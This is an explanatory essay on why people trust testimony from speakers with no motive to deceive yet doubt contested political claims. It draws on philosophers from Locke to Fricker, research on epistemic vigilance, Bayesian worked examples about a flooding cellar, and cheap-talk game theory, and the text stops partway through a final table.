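# Why people trust claims that nobody has an incentive to fabricate, and doubt contested political ones

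## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers use the word testimony for any claim that a person accepts or rejects on someone else's word, spoken or written. Most people learn nearly everything they know about geography, history and the news this way, but they do not believe all testimony equally. A listener usually believes a stranger at a bus stop who says that the number 12 goes to the station, but usually does not believe the same stranger about which party ruined the economy, or at least not on his word alone. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when testimony deserves belief, and psychologists have more recently run experiments on when people believe it.

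A woman reads in her newspaper that a new road bridge is 840 metres long, and she believes it. On the next page she reads that the government's housing policy has failed, a claim the main parties have argued over for a year, and she doubts it. She has checked neither claim.

Believing the newspaper's report about the bridge while doubting its other report would be inconsistent only if the newspaper were equally reliable on everything it printed. People do not ordinarily think of reliability that way. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she has one of her own to sell. She knows no less about her own print than about anyone else's, but she stands to gain from selling it. They argue that trust should vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but add that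 such fine adjustment takes mental effort and that people often rely on a general impression of the speaker instead.

So the reader can treat the two reports differently without contradicting herself, but she still needs a reason to think one is more likely to be true than the other. The fact that one is about politics is not enough by itself.

### Motive, stakes and dispute

The usual defence of her is that the length of a bridge is a low-stakes, uncontested fact. That phrase runs together three things which can come apart. One is the speaker's motive to deceive, meaning a gain that the speaker would get if people believed the claim even though it was false. Another is the stakes, meaning what the listener loses by being wrong. And then there is the matter of whether anybody disputes the claim. Leaving dispute aside for a moment, motive and stakes combine in four ways:

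| | The listener loses little by being wrong | The listener loses a lot by being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker has no motive to deceive** | A newspaper gives the length of a bridge | A fellow passenger tells a traveller which gate her flight leaves from |
| **The speaker has a motive to deceive** | An angler describes the fish that got away | A dealer describes the accident history of a used car |

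The departure gate example shows the difference between motive and stakes. Nobody gains by sending a traveller to the wrong gate, but she may miss her flight if she goes there. She will probably believe the other passenger and still glance at the departures board. She does this because looking takes only a second and the stakes are high, not because she suspects a lie. The angler has a motive to exaggerate, but little depends on the size of the fish, so the listener assumes it was a few inches shorter than claimed and doesn't check. Motive affects how likely a claim is to be false, while high stakes make a claim more worth checking but do not in themselves make it less likely to be true.

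People confuse a source's incentive to deceive with the harm a false belief would do them, because the two so often occur together. The dealer who sells a bad car gains what the buyer loses, and a swindler has little reason to lie about matters where his victims have nothing to lose. A disputed housing policy does not obviously fit this pattern. Unless the reader is looking for a house or works for the ministry, a false belief about the policy does her very little harm, since her vote is one among millions. In this respect, the political claim is more like the claim about the fish than the one about the used car. If she doubts it, the harm of being wrong is probably not the reason.

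Listeners also pay less attention when the stakes are low, which makes the bridge example harder to interpret. Sperber and colleagues describe someone who overhears a radio comment about a sport he neither follows nor cares about. He is unlikely to spend any effort deciding whether to believe it, though if forced to guess, he would probably say it was true. The newspaper reader might accept the 840 metres out of similar indifference rather than trust. But indifference cannot explain why a traveller takes a stranger's word for her gate, because she cares a good deal where her flight leaves from.

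A claim can be disputed whether or not anyone has an incentive to fabricate it. Two friends can disagree about the year a film came out when neither has anything to gain, and a manufacturer's boast about a new mattress can go unchallenged because nobody else has tested it. When two sources contradict each other, a listener can know that at least one of them is wrong without suspecting anyone of lying.

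The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke treated honesty, competence, motive and dispute as separate considerations. In *Of Probability*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he listed what a person should weigh in the testimony of others: the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's design where the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the account, and any contrary testimonies. In the next chapter he considered reports that nothing in the nature of things makes likely or unlikely, such as that a general called Julius Caesar once beat another called Pompey. Locke thought a person cannot help believing such a report when "unsuspected witnesses" agree on it and no writer contradicts them. When testimonies clash, he asked for "diligence, attention, and exactness". Because the Caesar report is free of both suspicion and contradiction,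 the example does not show how much each contributes to belief.

Locke also told a story that shows why belief shouldn't depend only on who is speaking. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange tales because he took him for a sober and fair man, but that now he was sure he was lying. The ambassador was telling the truth, but nothing in the king's experience resembled frozen water, and for him that outweighed the ambassador's good character. The newspaper's figure of 840 metres is easier to believe because many bridges are about that long. If the newspaper had printed 840 kilometres, the reader would have disbelieved it without considering the reporter's motives.

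### Lying and error

She would presumably have thought the 840 kilometres was a mistake. A newspaper can print a false statement because someone lied or because someone made a mistake. A reporter with no reason to lie about a bridge can still mistake feet for metres, or add the approach roads to the span. The lack of a motive rules out a lie but not a mistake. So to believe the figure, the reader has to think the reporter is both honest and competent, meaning likely to know the truth.

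Writers on testimony have long drawn this distinction. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle traced false statements and bad advice to three causes. Some speakers lack good sense and form false opinions. Others form true opinions but are too dishonest to state them. Still others are sensible and upright but do not wish their hearers well, so they may not recommend the course they know to be best. George Hooper, in an essay the Royal Society published in 1699, rated a reporter's credibility by integrity and ability, and divided ability into understanding what one hears and remembering it until one passes it on. Sperber and colleagues ask that an informant be competent and benevolent.

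Benevolence, meaning how much a speaker cares about the listener's interests as well as their own, requires more than the absence of a motive to lie. Sperber and colleagues point out that people assert things they do not regard as true out of indifference as well as malice. A bored clerk who guesses at a museum's closing time gains nothing from the visitor's wasted journey, but does not care enough to check. Saying that a reporter has no reason to lie about a bridge is therefore a fairly weak claim, because the reporter may also have no reason to get its length right.

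A motive can also distort a claim without anyone lying. Locke listed "passion" and "interest" alongside inadvertency and plain mistake as reasons writers misreport one another. The journalist who wrote the housing story may believe every word of it, having trusted the figures that suited her sympathies and looked for faults in the ones that did not. Her errors would then lean in a predictable direction, and the reader could allow for that without accusing her of deceit.

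The word "honest" blurs the same distinction. In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025) separate honesty as sincerity from honesty as accuracy and apply the difference to political speech. A politician who says what he feels can pass for honest in the first sense while getting his facts wrong. A motive to deceive threatens sincerity, but accuracy also requires competence.

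Newspaper readers seem to distinguish between a source's competence and its motives. In February 2023 Gallup, the polling company, and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, released a survey of Americans' views of national news organisations. According to Common Dreams, nearly three-quarters of respondents believed that these organisations have the resources and opportunity to report accurately and fairly, but only 23 per cent thought that they care about the best interests of their audience. Fortune (2023) added that 50 per cent disagreed with the statement that national news organisations do not intend to mislead, while 25 per cent agreed. That result is harder to interpret, because respondents had to disagree with a negative statement to express suspicion. Having resources is also not quite the same as being competent. But the gap of about fifty points between the first two answers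 is hard to attribute to wording. The survey asked about news organisations in general, so it leaves open how the same people would judge a particular report, such as one about a bridge.

### Credulity and the measures of belief

Doubt of the press on that scale seems at odds with the common complaint that people will believe anything. According to a page from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), fake news and internet hoaxes have revealed that people can be "astonishingly gullible". The page introduces the work of Timothy Levine, who studies lying and its detection and takes a much kinder view of people's readiness to believe.

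Credulity means believing more readily than the evidence warrants. A single false belief does not establish it, because the person may have had good evidence for that belief. If a misprint turns 840 metres into 480 in a description of a bridge, a reader who believes the printed figure has done nothing foolish. A person can also be credulous and turn out to be right, as when a man bets his savings on a horse because a fortune-teller named it, and the horse wins. The word has not always implied blame. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, used "Principle of Credulity" for the human disposition to believe what others say, which he thought God had matched with a disposition to speak the truth.

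Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine measures it as the proportion of messages that a listener judges honest, and he reports that this proportion always exceeds one half in his research. A high score doesn't by itself show that the listener made mistakes, because most of the messages may have been honest. A listener who hears 100 messages, 95 of them honest, and believes exactly those 95 scores 0.95 without making an error. Levine's measure also concerns honesty, whereas studies of news generally concern accuracy, and a sincere mistake is honest but inaccurate.

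Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, use two measures of how people judge news. Discernment is the ability to rate true statements as more accurate than false ones, regardless of one's overall readiness to believe. They calculate it as the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. Scepticism bias is a tendency to err more by rejecting true statements than by accepting false ones. They calculate it as the error on true news minus the error on false news. The first two rows below show two imaginary studies they use to illustrate why both measures are needed. The other rows add two extreme readers.

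| | True news accepted | False news accepted | Discernment | Scepticism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 50% | 20% | 30 points | +30 points |
| Study B | 80% | 50% | 30 points | −30 points |
| A reader who believes everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −100 points |
| A reader who believes nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | +100 points |

In study A the participants wrongly reject 50 per cent of the true news and wrongly accept 20 per cent of the false, which gives a scepticism bias of 30 points. In study B the two error rates are reversed, so the bias is −30. Both groups separate truth from falsehood equally well, but one leans towards doubt and the other towards belief. A researcher who only counts correct answers can miss such differences. On a test with equal numbers of true and false items, the extreme readers each get half right, although they respond in opposite ways. *Biased Judgment or Lack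 of Skill* raises this problem about many surveys of misinformation. Even a large negative number in the last column does not prove credulity, because it does not take into account the evidence the readers had.

The same person could show a truth bias in conversation and a scepticism bias when reading the news. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people lean towards belief in conversation because what they hear there is often true, and that they may not expect this of the news.

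### Is the doubt reasonable, and do people doubt in this way?

Selective scepticism means doubting some claims or sources more than others, as the newspaper reader does. Whether she is right to do so is a question for philosophy and probability theory. The answer depends on whether a motive to deceive makes a claim less likely to be true, and by how much, and on whether the lack of a motive gives her a positive reason to believe the claim or only removes a reason to doubt it. Whether people in general behave as she does is a question for experiments and surveys. Sperber and colleagues note that some philosophers link the two questions by assuming that people's actual habits of trust are probably reasonable and so offer some guide to what the norm should be. That assumption may be right, but even a universal habit can be a bad one, so each question needs its own evidence.

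Researchers disagree about what happens in a reader's mind when she reads a factual claim. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, holds that "people are honest unless they have a reason not to be", and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, doubting does not occur to them. Levine at first took this tendency to believe others, called truth bias, for lazy thinking. He later saw it as useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. Sperber and colleagues object that people could hardly notice reasons for suspicion unless they were already watching for them. They call this watchfulness epistemic vigilance, meaning the mental checks by which people guard against misinformation from others. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each keeps half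 an eye on where the others are going. Vigilance is therefore compatible with trust, unless the trust is blind. Both accounts predict that the reader will accept the claim about the bridge and hesitate over the one about housing policy, but they differ on whether she was checking anything when she read about the bridge.

Suppose that she votes for the governing party. A report that its housing policy has failed is then discordant news, meaning news that goes against the reader's political side. She may doubt it because she dislikes it, and use the newspaper's motives as an excuse. One morning's reading can't show whether she is responding to the motive or to her dislike. To find out, she would also have to read a newspaper that leans her way and announces that the policy has been a triumph. This news is concordant, meaning that it favours her side, but the newspaper still has a motive. If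 she is responding to motive, she should doubt this report too.

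## Whether the absence of a motive is a reason to believe

Suppose the reader doubts both newspapers about the housing policy but still believes the report about the bridge. If asked why, she might say that nobody has a reason to lie about the length of a bridge. She could mean this as evidence that the report is true, just as the reporter having measured the bridge himself would be evidence. Or she could mean only that she sees no reason to doubt the report, which she believed as soon as she read it. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether seeing no reason to doubt a report is enough to justify believing it.

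### Hume and Reid

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, held that people trust testimony only because experience has taught them that memories are fairly good, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that liars feel shame when caught. He thought experience also teaches people to be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or insist too violently, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

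Hume listed interest as a ground for suspicion, and his account implies that its absence is a ground for belief, though he did not list it as one. If interested witnesses have been wrong more often than witnesses in general, then disinterested ones have been wrong less often. Learning that a witness has nothing to gain is therefore evidence for the report, because it puts the report in a class with a better record. How much this adds depends on what the listener expected. A juror who had assumed that the witness was the defendant's business partner should be much more confident in the testimony on learning that the two have never met. But hardly anyone expects a reporter to have a stake in the length of a bridge, so learning that he has none adds almost nothing to a reader's confidence.

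In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later collection that includes his *Inquiry* of 1764, Thomas Reid argued that trust comes from nature rather than experience. He observed that children trust most and that experience restrains them. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would be weakest in children and grow as they learned more about people. He concluded that human judgement naturally tips towards belief "when there is nothing put into the opposite scale". On this view, a reader doesn't need evidence that a reporter is honest before believing him.

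Yet Reid also thought a lack of motive could count as evidence. He compared speaking the truth to eating, which people do from appetite, and lying to taking medicine, which nobody does for its own sake. He wrote that even the worst men never lie "without some temptation". He also listed several things that can make testimony far stronger than it naturally is, including the witnesses' disinterestedness, character and number, and the impossibility of collusion.

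Reid's claim about temptation is less useful to a listener than it looks. A man who doesn't know the way may invent directions to avoid seeming ignorant. If that wish counts as a temptation, Reid may well be right that nobody lies without one. But a listener can hardly ever know that a speaker is free of temptation in that sense.

Research on children partly supports his argument about childhood. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which two-year-olds often contradict statements they believe to be false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and accurate. But in *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian describes an experiment in which researchers told children that a puppet was a "big liar". Three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, whereas children of four and over inferred that the opposite of what it said was true. Perhaps children can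 choose the better of two speakers before they can reject what a lone speaker says. In any case, where trust comes from does not settle whether an adult has a right to it.

### The default right and Fricker's objection

Modern defenders of Reid's position have tried to establish that right. Sperber and colleagues describe an argument, which they associate with Tony Coady and other philosophers, that no common language could have become stable unless people mostly used it truthfully. A child who heard "it's raining" as often in dry weather as in wet would never learn what the words meant. If truthful speech is a condition of having a language at all, a listener can rely on what people say before she has tested any of them. The philosopher Tyler Burge compared communication, which passes a thought from one mind to another, with memory, which preserves it within one. He held that a person may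 "accept as true something that is presented as true" if she understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. On this principle, nobody needs to point out that a speaker has no reason to lie until someone raises a doubt.

The argument from language supports a weaker conclusion than this. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that a language would break down if people lied enough, but she thinks they could lie a great deal before it did, and that any one person could lie even more. Words could also keep their meanings if people spoke honestly about rain and cattle but lied constantly about their rulers.

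Fricker calls a blanket right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She also sets out another argument for this right, which she finds implicit in an early article by Coady. According to this argument, people often gain knowledge from testimony, but a listener generally cannot confirm for herself that a speaker is trustworthy. If people had no right to trust speakers without confirmation, they could not know most of what they have learned from others. They do know it, so they must have the right.

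Fricker agrees that people gain knowledge from testimony but argues that they can check speakers. She concedes that nobody could show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony, because every child acquires its language and its picture of the world by simply trusting adults. This is awkward for Hume if he meant that each person works out the reliability of testimony from her own observations. But Fricker thinks a listener only needs to know whether this speaker is trustworthy about this matter, and often she can tell. For example, a man notorious for his mistakes is probably right about what he had for breakfast, and a generally reliable woman may be less reliable about something she is emotionally involved in.

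Fricker's alternative to the blanket right is easy to confuse with it. She too thinks that a listener may take a speaker to be sincere unless there are signs of duplicity, but she requires the listener to be alert for those signs. Being alert means that the listener would pick up on anything wrong with the speaker's manner or circumstances. It doesn't require an interrogation, and Fricker thinks people usually do it without noticing. She is stricter about competence, which a listener may presume only on subjects people are nearly always right about, such as their own names, where they work, or familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, the listener needs to know something about the speaker's abilities or situation.

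### Directions to a café

Suppose a walker on a bridge asks a man coming the other way where the nearest café is, and he says it is by the steps at the far end. The two views agree about the simplest version of this case but disagree about some other versions.

| | With a blanket right to believe | On Fricker's view |
|---|---|---|
| The walker looks at the man, who seems an ordinary passer-by | She may believe him | She may believe him |
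| He is an ordinary passer-by, but she is reading her phone and would have missed any warning sign | She may believe him | She believes him blindly |
| He wears an apron with the café's name on it, but she is reading her phone and misses it | She may believe him | She believes him blindly |
| She sees the apron | She may believe him unless it is strong evidence that he is untrustworthy | She has to weigh it with whatever else she can tell about him |
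| He adds that the bridge is 840 metres long | She may believe him | She may believe him only if she has some reason to think he would know |

The man in the apron has a motive to deceive the walker, since there may be a nearer café behind her. If she misses the apron, she can truthfully say that she knows of no reason for him to lie, but only because she hasn't looked. If she looks and sees a passer-by with a rucksack instead, she can say the same thing based on what she has seen. This is evidence, though not conclusive, because he might own the café and be on his day off. A defender of the blanket right can agree that she now has more evidence than before, much as Reid did about disinterested witnesses, while denying that she needed it.

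The two views disagree about the remark about the bridge for a different reason. The man has no motive to lie about its length, but most people are poor judges of such lengths, and he may be guessing. The newspaper reader has more reason to believe the figure than the walker does, because she knows roughly how reporters get such figures, from the builders or the highways department. So even on Fricker's stricter view she can believe the report.

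Fricker bases the presumption of sincerity on the fact that nearly everyone who seems sincere is sincere. She accepts that listeners would have no right to the presumption in a community where this was false. It seems to follow that someone who has often found people insincere about politics should give up the presumption for political claims but keep it for everyday ones, such as directions to a café. A believer in the blanket right could reach the same result by treating that person's experience as a reason to doubt political claims. The two views therefore differ less about politics, where most listeners are already wary, than about casual remarks that nobody thinks to question.

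### The evolutionary argument for vigilance

Fricker's demand that listeners stay alert makes little sense unless alertness helps them. Sperber and colleagues argue that it must help, because otherwise people would not have gone on listening to each other. Speaking and listening both take effort, which people are unlikely to make without expecting some benefit. The listener hopes for true and relevant information, while the speaker wants the listener to think or act in a certain way, which a falsehood sometimes achieves better than the truth. People's interests overlap but rarely coincide, so speakers can often gain by misleading. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening did them more harm than good, and once nobody listened there would be no point in speaking.

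People talk to each other all the time. From this, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average, and that a tendency to be vigilant probably evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

By this reasoning, listeners should watch mainly for the speaker's interests. Sperber and colleagues think incompetence is a smaller danger, since other people are mistaken no more often than oneself. They also name situations where a speaker would gain nothing by misleading others, such as teaching her own children or coordinating a shared task. They add in a footnote that a speaker who could get what she wants equally well by truth or falsehood might prefer the truth because it is generally easier to manage.

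The footnote supplies a premise missing from the usual argument about motives. A speaker's lack of a reason to lie is evidence for what she says only if something inclines her towards the truth. Reid thought God had supplied this inclination. If honesty is simply less trouble than lying, a speaker with nothing to gain either way will tend to say what she believes, and a listener who knows she has nothing to gain has a positive reason to think her sincere.

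### Honest speakers or watchful listeners

The evolutionary argument shows that something must keep listening worthwhile, but not that listeners' vigilance does. Michaelian distinguishes two versions of it. In the stronger version, communication would collapse without vigilance, which is true only if lies are common enough to ruin anyone who believed everything. In the weaker version, communication would survive without vigilance, but listeners do better by being vigilant. For that to be true, they must catch enough lies to justify the mental effort and social awkwardness involved.

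Michaelian rejects both versions because people are bad at spotting lies. He puts their average accuracy at about 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50. They also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that examined this, five found that liars look away more than truth-tellers, six found that they do so less, and 35 found no relationship.

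Michaelian reasons that if listeners catch so few lies and communication has still survived, speakers cannot lie very often. He argues that three things deter them. Other people may refuse to deal with a known liar, and most people have learned to feel bad about lying. Lying is also hard work, because a liar has to invent a consistent story and hold back the truth while watching both himself and his listener. Listeners play a minor part in his account. They mostly believe what they hear, but become suspicious when a speaker behaves oddly.

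The same evidence challenges Fricker's view that a speaker's manner very frequently reveals insincerity. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, considers whether philosophers should concede that people can form reliable beliefs from testimony without monitoring, and thinks they need to make major revisions to their theories either way.

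But these experiments mostly test how well people read a speaker's manner. In a typical one, participants watch videotaped statements by strangers and say who is lying. Someone who cannot read a liar's face may still know that a dealer wants to sell the car, and if participants learn nothing about the speakers' interests, the experiment cannot show how well they would use such knowledge. Michaelian discounts the experiments with puppets because the researchers told the children beforehand which puppet was mean or dishonest, so the children had nothing to detect. The objection is fair if vigilance means detecting lies from behaviour. But a car buyer is in much the same position as those children, since she knows before the dealer speaks that he has something to gain.

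Michaelian's own account also gives listeners a reason to be selective. If people are honest mainly because lying brings punishment, guilt or mental strain, they should lie most where the gain outweighs these. Punishment deters only liars who might be caught, and Michaelian accepts that many claims are hard to verify. Anyone with a good map can check the length of a bridge, but whether a housing policy failed is harder to check because it depends partly on what would have happened without the policy. A politician who misleads people about it is therefore less likely to be caught. Guilt and mental strain also won't restrain a partisan who believes what she is saying. A reader could therefore accept that most testimony is reliable because speakers are honest, and still doubt a report that a housing policy failed.

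Some of the disagreement is over what counts as vigilance. Michaelian doesn't include finding out a lie afterwards, though the prospect of it helps to keep speakers honest. Sperber and colleagues presume that most communication is honest, and think listeners' vigilance partly explains this because it leaves fewer situations in which lying benefits the speaker. The two accounts make different predictions about a speaker who knows that nobody could ever find her out. People should lie much more then if fear of discovery keeps them honest, but only a little more if the main reasons are conscience and the mental effort of lying.

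### Truth or status

Joseph Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that they are watching for the truth. He thinks the case for epistemic vigilance depends on an argument that its proponents never state in full. The argument is that people's vigilance is reasonable, so it must serve some purpose, and that the only purpose it could serve is epistemic, meaning that it tracks signs of truth such as honesty and competence. Shieber thinks it could serve another purpose.

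Shieber suggests that people watch each other for signs of social rank to protect or improve their own, which he calls Machiavellian vigilance. Besides the research on lie detection, he cites a study in which adults and even children judged politicians' competence from photographs. Their judgements predicted election results with more than 70 per cent accuracy, although faces do not reveal intelligence, so voters were apparently responding to something that has little to do with competence. People are much better at judging rank. In another study, participants looked at photographs of pairs of employees and said which was senior. Their answers correlated with the real difference at 0.71 when they saw the two together, and at 0.60 when they saw them one at a time. Shieber adds that people are more eager to talk than to listen, which would be odd if they conversed mainly to gather information.

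People may still attend to motives despite this evidence, just as a pedestrian can watch for cars and also for acquaintances she wants to impress. The photographs didn't show what anyone stood to gain, so, like the videotapes, they could not test whether people consider interests. Shieber also argues that vigilance would not be worth the effort unless it were reliable, but that depends on how much effort it takes and which lies it catches. A shopkeeper who checks only fifty-pound notes will accept many forged tens, but may still save enough money to justify the time he spends checking.

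Shieber is also unfair to the theory he attacks, the theory of epistemic vigilance. He quotes the showman P. T. Barnum, who mocked the cynic who thinks any statement is as likely to be false as true and decides between them by asking whether truth or a lie would have "paid best". According to Shieber, the theory makes this man the normal case. But the cynic considers nothing except the motive. A listener who presumes that most people are honest, and trusts a speaker less when she sees that he has something to gain, is much more sensible.

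Shieber's suggestion is more plausible for politics. He cites experiments by other researchers in which people remembered who had sided with whom in a conversation better than they remembered what anyone had said. Someone with that kind of memory might well judge the housing report by whose side it helps, and think about its accuracy afterwards, if at all. Outside politics, the person of higher rank may be the one with a motive to lie. A judge selling her house might say that the cellar never floods, while the cleaner who has worked there for ten years, and who gains nothing from the sale, says that it floods every winter. If people attend only to rank, we should expect buyers to believe the judge.

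## Calculating how much doubt a motive should add

An owner who is selling her house and a cleaner who has worked there for ten years both know whether the cellar floods. A buyer has more reason to believe that it stays dry if the cleaner says so than if the owner does. The buyer can use probability theory to calculate how much more, if he can estimate how likely each of them would be to say it if it were true and if it were false.

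The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far evidence should change the probability of a claim. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), has seven chances in twelve. For testimony, the rule is:

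odds after hearing the claim = odds before hearing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by how often he would make it if it were false. A speaker who would say the same thing either way has a ratio of 1, so his words should not change the listener's mind at all.

### Three people vouch for a cellar

Suppose 30 per cent of the cellars in a street stay dry all winter, and a buyer viewing a house there knows nothing else about it. The odds that its cellar stays dry are then 3 to 7. Now somebody tells her that the cellar stays dry.

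Suppose the cleaner says the cellar stayed dry. She has nothing to gain and she pays attention. When a cellar stays dry, she says so 95 per cent of the time, and when it floods, she calls it dry 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for her report is therefore 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 19 gives odds of about 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 per cent.

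The owner knows the cellar equally well, but she wants to sell. In 40 per cent of the cases where she would otherwise say it floods, she says it stays dry. If it is dry, she says so 97 per cent of the time (95, plus 40 per cent of the remaining 5). If it floods, she calls it dry 43 per cent of the time (5, plus 40 per cent of the remaining 95). The ratio of 97 to 43 is only about 2.3, so the buyer should be about 49 per cent confident that the cellar stays dry.

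A neighbour has no stake in the sale, but he has been in the cellar only twice and is more or less guessing. He calls a dry cellar dry 60 per cent of the time and a flooding one dry 40 per cent of the time. That is a ratio of 1.5, so his word raises the buyer's confidence that the cellar is dry to only about 39 per cent.

The same results appear if each of them speaks about 1,000 such houses, 300 with dry cellars and 700 with cellars that flood:

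| Speaker | Dry cellars called dry | Flooding cellars called dry | Chance that a cellar called dry is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner (careful, no motive) | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| Owner (careful, with a motive) | 291 | 301 | 49% |
| Neighbour (careless, no motive) | 180 | 280 | 39% |

The owner's motive barely changes what she says about dry cellars, but it raises the number of flooding cellars she calls dry from 35 to 301. Even so, the buyer learns more from her than from the neighbour, who has no reason to lie but is less able to judge whether a cellar floods.

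The neighbour would be a better source than the owner if the owner's motive swayed her in more than about 64 per cent of the cases where she would otherwise have admitted to flooding. If it swayed her every time, she would call every cellar dry, and the buyer's confidence that this one was dry would fall back to 30 per cent. Even a motive that swayed her in only 10 per cent of those cases would lower the buyer's confidence from 89 per cent to 74.

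Political leaders face the same choice between knowledge and impartiality. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) shows that more competent advisers sometimes give less informative advice. The cellar example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that knowing more never makes a speaker less candid.

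Who makes a claim matters less when the claim was probable to begin with. In a street where 90 per cent of cellars stay dry, the cleaner's word would raise the buyer's confidence to 99 per cent, the owner's to 95 and the neighbour's to 93.

One newspaper report can convince a reader that a new bridge is exactly 840 metres long, even though she would have thought that exact length very unlikely beforehand. A raffle with 100 tickets shows why. The steward misreads the winning number one time in ten, and when he does, he is equally likely to name any of the other 99. In 1,000 draws, ticket 57 wins about ten times, and he announces it correctly in about nine of them. In the other 990 draws he makes about 99 mistakes, and about one of them is to announce 57. So when he announces 57, he is right nine times out of ten, although the ticket had only one chance in a hundred before he spoke.

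Suppose the steward reads accurately but holds ticket 57, and that one time in ten when it loses, he announces it anyway. In 1,000 draws he announces 57 truthfully ten times and falsely 99 times, so the chance that he is telling the truth when he announces it falls to about 9 per cent. He gives in to his motive much less often than the owner of the house does, but it reduces his credibility far more, because only one of the hundred possible numbers would profit him and all his false announcements name that number.

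### When checking pays

The stakes do not appear in these calculations, but they matter when the listener decides whether to check a claim. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of error multiplied by the harm it would cause is greater than the burden of checking. Forecasters use the same rule for precautions against bad weather. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and so is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10 per cent.

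Suppose the cleaner tells both a weekend guest and the buyer that the cellar stays dry. Both should be 89 per cent sure, which leaves an 11 per cent chance that she is wrong. The guest wants to leave a box of old magazines down there, worth £3 to him. His expected loss is about 33p, but asking the neighbours would take ten minutes, which he values at £2, so he should leave the box without asking. Even if he had heard it from the owner, his expected loss would be about £1.50, which is still less than £2.

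The buyer would overpay by £10,000 if the cellar floods. Her expected loss is about £1,100, so she should pay £300 for a survey if it would find the problem, even though she believes the cleaner just as firmly as the guest does. A survey that missed three out of four flooding cellars would save her only about £275 on average, which is less than it costs.

The same rule explains why a newspaper reader might doubt a report that the government's housing policy has failed but not check it. Reading the evidence would take her an evening, and being wrong would hardly affect her, so she can reasonably remain in doubt.

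### When talk costs nothing

The owner in the example lies at a fixed rate whatever the buyer does. A real seller might exaggerate more if she knew that buyers discounted her word, and buyers who expected this would discount it further. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. They use the term "cheap talk" for statements that affect the outcome only through the listener's response.

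*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the problem with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. In the simplest case, Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she were able and find it stressful if she were not. She and Rayco both want her in the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. In another case, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability even if she lacked it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

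*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model, which covers the cases in between. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and Sally wants Rayco to overestimate hers by 10 points. She doesn't want a larger overestimate, because it would put her in a job she couldn't do.

Sally can't credibly give an exact figure. If Rayco believed it, she would add 10 points. If Rayco then subtracted 10, she would add 20, and so on. But she can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose both understand "low" to mean below 30 and "high" to mean above 30. Rayco's best guess is the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If Sally's ability is 25, she would like Rayco to think 35. That is 20 points from 15 and 30 points from 65, so she truthfully says "low". If her ability is 35, she would like Rayco to think 45, which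 is closer to 65, so she truthfully says "high". At exactly 30, she doesn't mind which she says. No applicant gains by lying, even though each would like to seem better than she is.

With two grades, the dividing line has to be at 50 minus twice the exaggeration that Sally wants. If the line were at 50, Rayco would guess 25 for a "low" applicant and 75 for a "high" one. An applicant of 45 who wants to seem like a 55 would then call herself high, because 55 is closer to 75 than to 25. When Sally wants to exaggerate by 25 points, the line falls to zero and every applicant calls herself high.

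If she wants less than about 8.3 points, her words can convey more than two grades. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general condition, and *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a formula for the thresholds. On Sally's scale they are:

| How much better she wants to seem | Most grades her words can convey |
|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 1, so Rayco learns nothing |
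| From about 8.3 up to 25 points | 2 |
| From about 4.2 up to 8.3 points | 3 |
| From 2.5 up to about 4.2 points | 4 |

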